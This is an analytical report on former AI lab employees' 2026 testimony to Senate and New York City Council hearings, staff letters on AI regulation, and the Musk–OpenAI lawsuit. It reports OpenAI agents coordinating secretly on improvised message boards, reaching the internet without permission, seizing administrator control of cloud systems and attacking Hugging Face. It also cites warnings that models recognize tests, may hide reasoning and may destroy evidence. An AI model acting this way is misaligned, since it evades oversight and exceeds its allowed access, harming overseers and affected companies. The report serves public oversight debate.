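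Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to automate AI research. AIs already write almost all the code at such companies, he said, and the labs have begun training them to do the rest of the research. He guessed that the labs had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, he said, and would depend on the AIs' own explanations to understand what the company was doing.

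He gave three reasons to expect that people will get worse at noticing when such systems pursue the wrong aims. Models increasingly recognize tests, so their behavior in them reveals less about how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but he expects this to stop being reliable. And models are becoming so good at hacking that they may be able to destroy the evidence of what they did.

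Other witnesses, who had never worked for OpenAI, gave similar warnings. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told senators that within two years labs could have fully automated AI researchers (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). When a senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people couldn't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and something they couldn't fully understand.

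*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, concludes that there is good evidence of rapid progress toward automating AI research, but that people understand much less about how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. Kokotajlo's date is therefore easier to defend than his description of the result as a "recipe for disaster". Nobody can check either claim before the end of 2028, and he left OpenAI too long ago for his job there to add much to the forecast.

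His main policy proposal was to shrink the share of computing power that labs use for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way, and suggested cutting this to about 10%. The rest could go to serving customers, lowering prices and safety research.

A lab that has 100 units of computing power and spends 50 on AI research would spend 10 under the proposal and free 40. If its total supply then doubled every year, the 10% for research would pass the original 50 units after about two years and four months. A fixed share would thus slow research sharply at first, but only temporarily if the lab kept buying chips. The lab could also relabel ordinary research as safety research, which is hard for outsiders to detect, as OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety showed.

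Several senators also raised objections about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls its internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI gave him no special insight into what the Chinese government would do.

### Checking Kokotajlo's facts

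Kokotajlo's sharpest complaint was that OpenAI had limited outside scrutiny. He told the senators that there had been "multiple rogue swarms", that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one, and that METR had only six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

The facts are right. METR and OpenAI agreed on a scope that left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

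Kokotajlo left out that the original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in their data, and METR called the company "very forthcoming". They eventually went through about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with AI tools, and talked in some depth with nine researchers. A senator who heard only Kokotajlo would have thought OpenAI less cooperative, just as Saunders had left senators with a slightly exaggerated idea of o1-preview.

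METR's praise also deserves less weight. It disclosed that its worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future had influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Kokotajlo doesn't need OpenAI's permission to do his work, so he could complain more bluntly than METR's president, Chris Painter, who sat on the same panel and asked for more public reporting of incidents.

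Kokotajlo also said that one swarm had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure. OpenAI had confirmed this in August. On 19 July its agents gained administrator control of a cluster of its cloud computers and opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The company found no effect on customer data.

According to Gioino, Kokotajlo said in New York that OpenAI had taken days to find out that its agents were coordinating in secret. This was too generous to OpenAI, which says one of its teams saw agents using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission around 26 May, eight weeks before the company linked its agents to Hugging Face. The staff who let the test continue after the 27 June alert had also traced the alert to an improvised message board, though OpenAI said the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood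 its significance.

One of Kokotajlo's claims is harder to check. He said the agents "apparently" had reasonable scores in tests of whether they behaved as OpenAI intended. He had left the company more than two years before the attack, so his knowledge was secondhand at best, and he was honest to qualify the claim. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the scores.

### The company witnesses in New York

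All 51 council members met as one committee at the New York hearing, for the first time since 2022. They were considering ten bills, including one that would let people harmed by AI sue its developers and another that would require that a person be able to shut down some systems. Only Meta had agreed to take part before Council Speaker Julie Menin's office warned the companies that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*. SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena.

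Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The other three companies chose policy staff as their sworn witnesses: Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta.

The threat of a subpoena can get a company to a hearing, but the company still chooses its witness. Kevin Dugan reported in The Wall Street Journal that when council members asked about the researchers OpenAI had just fired, Dwyer said she had not been involved and didn't know whether they had been fired for sharing information. That may well have been true, so putting her under oath didn't get council members an answer. A company called to testify on a listed subject in an American federal lawsuit must prepare its witness to give the information reasonably available to the company. Legislative hearings generally have no such rule, though a committee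 can ask a company to prepare its witness in the same way when it invites the company.

Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst case. The companies refused to give a number, but the former employees were willing to, which was the clearest contrast of the day.

| Question | Former employees | Company witnesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is the worst case? | Coxon: loss of control is more likely than not. Turner: roughly a one-in-three chance of an AI takeover | Dwyer: "I don't know", but even 1% would be unacceptable. None of the four gave a figure |
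| Can labs control their systems? | Coxon: nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. Kokotajlo: labs are poor at noticing failures | Dwyer: labs should train only models that they can make an extremely strong case for controlling |
| What should government do? | Coxon: slow the development of frontier models. Kokotajlo: slow it and require more transparency | Friend: pass a comprehensive federal framework. Graham: "smart regulation", with a role for states and cities |

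Menin called Dwyer's answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT. Dwyer was right that a legislator doesn't need a precise figure to conclude that the risk is too high, but the size of the risk affects how much we should give up to reduce it. Suppose a rule would halve the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8.5 million New Yorkers. On average, the rule would save 42,500 lives if the chance is 1% and 850,000 if it is 20%. Either number would justify considerable expense, but the second would justify far more disruption.

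The former employees' estimates don't solve this problem, since neither comes from a method that anyone could check. Graham's refusal to give an estimate is still revealing, because he could have repeated the 10% to 25% that his chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given publicly. Senior people at Anthropic evidently find it easier to give such numbers in interviews than its witness did under oath. People who favor the dissenters would predict this, although Graham may not have agreed with Amodei's estimate.

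The answers about control conflict more directly. Coxon told the council, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. If he is right, Dwyer's standard would stop OpenAI from training its current models. He probably overstated, because the labs control their systems in many ordinary ways. He may have meant that nobody can guarantee control. OpenAI had also told the council in a letter that its safety work "can mean pausing training to strengthen safeguards", according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. A council member could have asked what evidence OpenAI would need before resuming training.

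Neither side was much help on legal liability. Menin asked who was responsible when a model caused serious financial harm or death, and got few direct answers. Friend repeated Google's view that whatever is illegal without AI is still illegal with it, which doesn't explain who has broken the law when an agent acts on its own. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had given the senators a better answer five days earlier. He said that negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws might apply, but that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is a problem when no person intended the attack. For the most serious harms, he recommended strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

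### New facts and old opinions

Most of what the former employees told lawmakers was already public.

| Claim | Kind | Public before the hearings? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo: METR could investigate one incident, for six days | Inside fact | Yes, in METR's report |
| Kokotajlo: agents compromised OpenAI's own systems | Inside fact | Yes, in OpenAI's report |
| Kokotajlo: 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Forecast | He and others had published similar forecasts |
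| Coxon: loss of control is more likely than not | Forecast | Largely, in his September posts |
| Coxon: lab staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully | Inside fact | Partly |
| Coxon: his last work at Anthropic aimed to automate his own job | Inside fact | Possibly new |
| Turner: Google signed with the Pentagon before its executives finished evaluating his proposals | Inside fact | Largely, in his account of why he resigned |

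Coxon's two inside facts were the most useful because they described how people worked at a lab a month earlier, which neither METR nor a company's policy staff would ordinarily see. One of them has some support from another lab. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent current OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Two researchers' accounts can't show what thousands of engineers do, but lawmakers could ask each lab what share of AI-written code a person reads before the lab uses it.

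An unnamed OpenAI employee may have added more than any of the witnesses. The employee had told Time magazine that the Hugging Face attack felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal (2026) quoted this in a letter to Altman on 9 September and asked for a list of every such incident. OpenAI's August report had already described several earlier ones. On 17 September the company announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). This fits what the employee said, though OpenAI may have found those cases only after it started looking.

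Kokotajlo's point about the limits on METR's investigation was already public, but he repeated it under oath and in a form that people would remember. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) had mentioned the limits, and Blumenthal had asked OpenAI about them three weeks before the hearing. Kokotajlo could also claim to have drawn attention to what mattered in long documents. OpenAI's report runs to 37 pages and METR's to 91, according to the same article, and few senators will have read both.

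Former employees weren't the only people alarmed, either. One of METR's investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, shortly after the report came out. Painter was probably the best witness on the attack, because his organization had read the logs, but neither he nor Kokotajlo was in a position to say how much of OpenAI's code people still read.

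### After the executives agreed

By the time of the hearings, the heads of three labs had accepted the dissenters' basic request. The weekend after Coxon's resignation, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026). Coxon may have hastened this, but Amodei also cited the Hugging Face attack, and in July lab employees had already asked for ways to slow down.

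Coxon still thought disaster more likely than Amodei did, but both thought it likely enough to justify slowing down. The more practical disagreement was about whether the labs had started to slow down. Coxon told the council that the companies were being "extremely reckless", although a month earlier he had said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. The two statements are consistent if he thinks the race is reckless even when each lab is careful. Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet" and that the US government should step in.

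He also proposed a test. If the labs really slowed down, he said, the trendlines of progress toward automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downward, and outsiders would know that the talk wasn't a ploy to win favorable regulation. This is a sensible test of sincerity, because slowing down would let competitors catch up, a risk a lab doesn't take by publishing an essay about it.

But the test takes time. Suppose the length of the tasks a lab's AI can do doubles every four months, and the lab then slows down so that it doubles every eight. After eight months, the tasks are twice as long instead of four times as long. If the measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, outsiders won't be able to detect the slowdown much sooner than that. With these invented numbers, a slowdown that began on the day Kokotajlo testified would not be clear until about the end of May 2027.

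A lab could also appear to slow down by keeping its best model private, so somebody would have to measure unreleased models. A real slowdown might have other causes, such as a shortage of chips. If the trend continues unchanged, the lab hasn't slowed down, but that doesn't prove its chief executive was insincere. Amodei might want a slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone.

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model by six weeks. The delay is some evidence of restraint, but it wouldn't satisfy Kokotajlo, because a single delay moves the trendline six weeks later without making it less steep. To pass his test, Anthropic would have to keep delaying or train more slowly.

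### From the hearings to December

The Senate hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hawley was preparing a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill drew more on the attack and Ohm's area of law than on anything Kokotajlo had proposed. Hawley had scheduled the hearing for the day before OpenAI's answers to his 16 questions were due, so the senators may not have had those answers when they questioned the witnesses.

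The day before the Senate hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed voluntary safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

In New York, Menin said before the hearing that she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena against SpaceX's AI unit. The warning that brought in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will work again only if ignoring a council subpoena has consequences.

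The largest shift by December was in company positions. On 30 November, Amodei called for the government to have the power to halt development, which is close to the intervention Kokotajlo had called for two months earlier. Congress was busy with Jensen Huang and Nvidia, the subjects of most entries for the last week of November in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned technology investigations.

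Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship when the Democrats take over the Senate in January. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that policymakers don't know how many agent incidents companies have never reported. To find out, a new chair could subpoena each lab's incident logs and then call the employees who wrote them to testify.

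## Do the dissenters speak for many colleagues or few? The letters on SB 1047 and on slowing AI development

The three former employees who testified in New York in October 2026 had left labs that employ thousands of people. Lawmakers have more reason to listen to them if most of those people privately agree. Nobody seems to have published a poll of lab staff, so the usual evidence is signatures on letters, and the totals vary widely. In November 2023, over 90% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return. Ten months later, fewer than 1% of them signed a letter supporting a California safety bill that the company opposed.

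### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in early 2024. By August it covered models whose training cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No existing model met both thresholds, according to the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*.

SB 1047 would have required the developer of such a model to publish a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and hire an outside auditor. The developer would also have needed a way to turn off any model it directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have legally protected employees who warned the attorney general of an unreasonable risk.

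SB 1047 would have made developers liable for damage only under narrow conditions. For example, an attacker might use a covered model to shut down a power grid and cause $600 million of damage, which is above the bill's $500 million threshold. The developer would have to pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care and the attacker couldn't have done the same with a search engine or a weaker model. The outcome would probably depend on whether the developer had run its own cyberattack tests and fixed the problems it found.

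### Why the labs disagreed

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Meta had a particular reason to worry, because the bill might have made it liable for what strangers did with its Llama models, whose weights it published for anyone to download. The AI Alliance, a group launched by Meta and IBM, called the requirements technically infeasible in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*.

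Other businesses objected to the bill's details. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies complained of "unrealistic guarantees", liability regardless of fault, and a rule requiring companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities. The complaint about fault is hard to reconcile with the reasonable-care condition.

Anthropic had asked for amendments and got many of them. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It thought the main benefit was honesty, since nothing then prevented a lab from misleading the public about its safety plan or test results. It still disliked the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm had occurred, and called the whistleblower protections "overly expansive".

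Anthropic already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required, so compliance would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival without one. But Anthropic would have had to obey the bill, and it said the burden was probably feasible for companies like itself. Its statement is better evidence about the cost of compliance than predictions by startups that the bill would have exempted.

### OpenAI's letter and the reply

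OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day, in a letter signed by Jason Kwon, that it supported the aim of safe development but opposed the bill. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo answered a day later in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Newsom and the legislature's leaders.

| OpenAI, 21 August 2024 | Saunders and Kokotajlo, 22 August 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
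| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks such as biological weapons are matters of national security, so the federal government should regulate them | Congress won't act in time, and if it does, its law can override California's | Congress hasn't passed a frontier safety law |
| Federal efforts are already under way, including President Biden's executive order and voluntary commitments | These don't protect whistleblowers or stop a lab from releasing a dangerous product | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
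| The bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California | OpenAI made a similar threat about the EU's AI Act and stayed, and moving wouldn't help because the bill covers anyone doing business in the state | Untested, though OpenAI and Anthropic stayed after the milder SB 53 took effect |
| One set of federal rules is better than a patchwork of state laws | The bill mostly enforces what OpenAI has already promised to do | California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier safety laws |

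Saunders and Kokotajlo were right about Congress, but anyone who followed it could have made the same forecast. Working at OpenAI helped them with only one of these disputes, whether the public could rely on the company's voluntary promises. They cited the exit agreements, the unapproved use of GPT-4 in India, and the firing of a colleague "in part" for raising security concerns. The first two have held up well, and OpenAI disputes the third.

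They wrote that federal efforts were plainly no substitute for the bill and that "OpenAI knows as much", but both had resigned months earlier and couldn't have known what Kwon believed in August. Altman could also answer their charge that he had called for regulation and then opposed it, because in 2023 he had asked the Senate for a federal licensing agency, not for state laws.

But the federal bills that OpenAI endorsed in its letter make that answer less convincing. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would have given researchers computing power, and the third would have paid for education in AI. None would have required OpenAI to test a model or publish a safety plan. Wiener said OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was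 nearly true, because Kwon objected to a state agency enforcing the safety plans but didn't say any duty was too hard to meet.

### Thirty-seven names

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, current and former lab employees published a statement supporting it. It had 113 signatures at release, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, and around 120 according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. The signers, who knew more about testing models than about the economics of California startups, said it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier labs to test whether their models could cause severe harm.

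Many of the signers weren't contradicting an employer. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, which leaned toward the bill, and Rob Keele ran the legal team at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, supported it. Others had already left their labs. The San Francisco Standard, as quoted by Tech.co, counted 37 signers who worked for companies that opposed the bill.

| Employer | Signers on staff | Approximate staff, 2024 | Share |
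| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 19 | 2,600 | 0.7% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 1,700 | 0.9% |
| Meta | 3 | 1,200 (AI research only) | 0.3% |
| All three | 37 | 5,500 | 0.7% |

The staff numbers are rough public estimates, and Meta's is the least reliable. Counting everyone at Google and Meta, including people who sell advertising, would bring the shares close to zero, while counting only researchers would raise them.

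We can't tell from the 15 OpenAI signatures how many of the company's 1,700 employees favored the bill. If 5% did, about one in six of those 85 people signed, and if half did, about one in 57 of those 850 signed. Both are plausible. Some supporters may not have signed because they feared for their jobs, hadn't seen the letter, or thought they didn't know enough about legislation.

The rival *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto is a useful comparison, because employees who agreed with their company risked nothing by signing it. Its 228 signers include one person who gave OpenAI as an employer (Lukasz Kaiser), one who gave Google, three who gave Meta, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who signed as a New York University professor. If 37 signatures show that few staff supported the bill, these six show that even fewer opposed it.

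That conclusion wouldn't be safe either. Staff who opposed the bill had little reason to sign anything, since their companies had already written to Sacramento. The veto letter's signers were mostly startup founders and investors, so it may never have reached many people at the labs. The earlier calculation, in which ten or more accusers were strong evidence of trouble at a lab, doesn't apply here, because the 37 backed a bill and didn't accuse their employers of anything.

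### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he said that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model.

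He didn't accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress didn't act, as long as it was based on evidence.

The bill's supporters had an answer to Newsom's point about size. The cost threshold spared small companies, and Anthropic had listed that as a reason to be less worried about innovation. A bill that covered small specialized models would have applied to the startups whose founders were asking for the veto. But the employees didn't address any of this in their letter. They knew whether labs could test their models, while Newsom's doubts were mostly about which models the law should cover, so 370 signatures probably would not have changed his mind.

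A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law without the liability and shutdown rules. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

### The letter for Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and the total soon passed 700. The signers threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. He was back at OpenAI within five days.

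Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value at the start of the year. An engineer whose vested units were worth $1.5 million at that price would have had about $500,000 at the earlier valuation, and perhaps nothing if the staff had left. One employee's signature would not have saved the sale, but its absence was easy to notice.

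Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that staff had been told the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that people were afraid to oppose him. She lost that fight and isn't a neutral witness. But the behavior of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also suggests that a signature revealed little about a person's view of Altman. Sutskever voted for the firing as a director, three days later signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and left the company the following May.

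The 2023 signers were formally dissenters, because the board had the legal authority to speak for OpenAI. But the senior executives were on their side, and Altman was likely to be running either OpenAI or their new team at Microsoft. Employees who wanted to stay on good terms with their future boss therefore had a reason to sign, whereas in 2024 the same wish was a reason not to.

### Pacing the Frontier

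*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any lab to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

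*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signers on the first day. There were 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

| Employer | Signers on the first day | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

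The number of OpenAI employees who signed rose from 15 in 2024 to 330. Even if its staff had tripled to about 5,100, the share signing would have risen from 0.9% to about 6.5%. In the meantime, the models had become far more capable and the attack had frightened people. Signing had also become much safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both companies endorsed the letter within a day, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz.

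The number of signatories from Google rose about tenfold, from 19 to 191, although Mowshowitz doesn't list Google among the endorsers. This suggests that company endorsement wasn't the only cause of the increase. But the 2024 count covers only Google DeepMind, and some of its executives signed in 2026, so Google's staff also had some protection in signing.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, signing the letter on slowing AI development wasn't dissent, because the signers weren't contradicting their employers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company is unlikely to help write a letter that accuses it of something, and this letter placed no duty on any lab, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed several. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn, Jasmine Wang,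 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all signed by name, but the head of safety had too, so their signatures probably weren't the reason for the dismissals.

An endorsed letter can still be informative. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, commented that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab, and in China, see that the others also want to slow down. Axios described the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do. If so, knowing that rivals would like to slow down doesn't help unless somebody can enforce an agreement. Klingner's hope fits an assurance game, in which each lab would rather slow down if it is confident that the others will. Public signatures can supply some of that confidence, and more of it when chief executives sign too.

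Seventy signers left public comments, some of which contradict their employers. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that the industry gives safety momentary attention before "it's right back to the race again". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called building things smarter than people without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal".

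Others signed with reservations. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be well planned. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

Jacob Coxon also signed, about six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. The letter shows only that more than a thousand colleagues agreed with him about wanting the option to slow down. Lawmakers who hear him say that disaster is more likely than not might assume that those colleagues agree with that too. Hadfield and Coxon signed the same sentence but disagreed about nearly everything that would make a legislator act on it.

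The growing number of lab employees who share a worry may also partly reflect whom the labs hire. Micah Carroll, Erik Jenner, Felix Binder, Josh Engels and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov were graduate students when they signed the academics' letter for SB 1047 in 2024. By July 2026 all five had signed *Pacing the Frontier* as employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic. They were worried before they joined the labs, a point Ben Goertzel also made about Coxon.

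No letter from lab staff against pacing seems to have appeared. The labs had championed open models a few days earlier, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but a person could consistently support both open models and pacing. Most employees signed nothing. Anthropic has several thousand staff, and although its chief executive signed, the share of staff who did was far below the 90% of OpenAI's staff who signed a letter in 2023, so there was probably little pressure to sign. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, not cared, or been away.

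### What a survey could settle

An anonymous survey with a random sample would answer this question much better than any letter, but no public survey of frontier lab staff appears to exist. The nearest is probably *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), for which Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society and got 51 replies. Nearly all agreed that labs should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. On average, lab employees agreed with the proposed practices more than the other respondents did. But the sample was small, the researchers chose whom to invite, and the answers predate SB 1047 and the attack on Hugging Face.

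A lab could run its own survey, though staff who fear retaliation might not trust it. An independent pollster would need staff lists, which the labs could supply voluntarily or under subpoena. The sample could be small. If 300 randomly chosen people at a lab of 5,000 answered, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points.

Getting people to answer is harder. Suppose the pollster invites 750 people, 300 reply, and 60% of those say that the lab rushes its safety tests. The true figure would be 24% if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, and 84% if they all agreed. Letters have a much worse version of this problem, since more than 99% of OpenAI's staff didn't sign the one about SB 1047.

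A technique that grew out of a 1965 proposal by the statistician Stanley Warner could help frightened employees answer. Each person privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. Those who roll a one say yes, those who roll a six say no, and everyone else tells the truth. If 130 of 300 people say yes, about 50 of them did so because they rolled a one. The other 80 were among the roughly 200 who answered truthfully, so about 40% really believe it. Even if the lab gets hold of the replies, it can't tell whether any one person's yes was sincere. The margin of error is wider, at about 8.4 points instead of the 5.5 for a direct question.

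A poll's questions matter as much as its method. A poll on whether governments should slow AI would be politically useful because it would show legislators what lab staff want, but it wouldn't show that the staff are right. A poll on whether a lab skipped a test would be of little use, because so few people would know. Polling suits claims about how a lab generally behaves, such as Saunders's charge that OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigor, or Coxon's statement that people no longer check AI-written code very carefully. Thousands of employees can observe those things. If 60% of engineers said they seldom read the code they approve, Coxon's claim would no longer rest on one person's word.

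A committee would also want the results broken down by team, since safety testers and salespeople see different things. The pollster would have to refuse for the smallest teams, because a manager who learned that all six members of a team think the lab rushes its tests would know how each of them had answered.

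## What do courts do with former employees' evidence? Amicus briefs and trial testimony

A survey can show how many people at a lab hold an opinion, but finding out what a chief executive told staff at one meeting requires questioning the people who were there. A trial court is better equipped to do that than a pollster or most legislators.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, sued it in federal court in August 2024, saying that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had abandoned its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. In 2025 the judge refused a brief from twelve former employees. In 2026 one of the twelve testified to a jury, and OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined her.

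### How a trial court treats an amicus brief

The federal rules of procedure for civil trial courts don't mention amicus briefs, so judges decide for themselves whether to accept one. They often ask whether the brief offers a perspective that the parties' own lawyers can't. Anyone who wants to file one has to ask the judge for permission, called leave. Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, did this in Musk's case with its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), and included the usual proposed brief and draft order for the judge to sign. She accepted the brief.

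A judge may adopt an argument from an amicus brief, but people who want a court to act on their account of events have to give that account under oath.

| Form | Under oath? | Can the other side question the author? | Use to the court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amicus brief | No | No | Argument, if the judge allows it |
| Declaration | Yes | Only if a lawyer arranges it | Evidence for many rulings before trial, but usually hearsay at the trial itself |
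| Deposition (recorded questioning before trial) | Yes | Yes | Lawyers can sometimes play parts of it to the jury |
| Live testimony | Yes | Yes, in front of the jury | Evidence |

### What the twelve wanted to tell the judge

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request on 11 April 2025 for twelve clients, most of whom had worked on safety or policy. Four of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, had also signed the Right to Warn letter. The other eight were Todor Markov, Rosemary Campbell, Steven Adler, Richard Ngo, Gretchen Krueger, Jeffrey Wu, Girish Sastry and Neil Chowdhury.

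OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm that sold its products. In December 2024 the company announced that the arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would keep shares but lose control.

The twelve told the judge that nonprofit control was one of the reasons they had joined. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, some said they had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) adds that the brief described a company-wide meeting in late 2020 where staff heard how important the nonprofit's control was. Old recruiting emails and a recording of the meeting could confirm these inside facts.

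Their safety argument concerned a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. If a rival were six months from AGI and OpenAI were worth $300 billion, its valuation that spring, keeping the promise might destroy much of that value. The twelve argued that a nonprofit board could still order OpenAI to keep the promise, but that shareholders would want to race and might cut corners on safety to catch up.

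That is a forecast about how directors would behave, and OpenAI's history complicates it. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days, so the control that the twelve wanted to preserve may already have been weaker in practice than it was legally.

Musk owned a competing lab, xAI, and a court order blocking the restructuring would have helped it, since much of OpenAI's new funding depended on finishing the change by the end of the year. Markov denied that he and the others were taking Musk's side, writing on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and was about the public interest, according to The Decoder. Their request fits that account, because leaving OpenAI under its nonprofit would not have given Musk any control over it, though it would still have helped xAI.

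### Todor Markov's declaration

Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, attached a three-page sworn declaration. In *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) quotes him as saying that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his part in the exit agreements. Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other important things too, and called the charter "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

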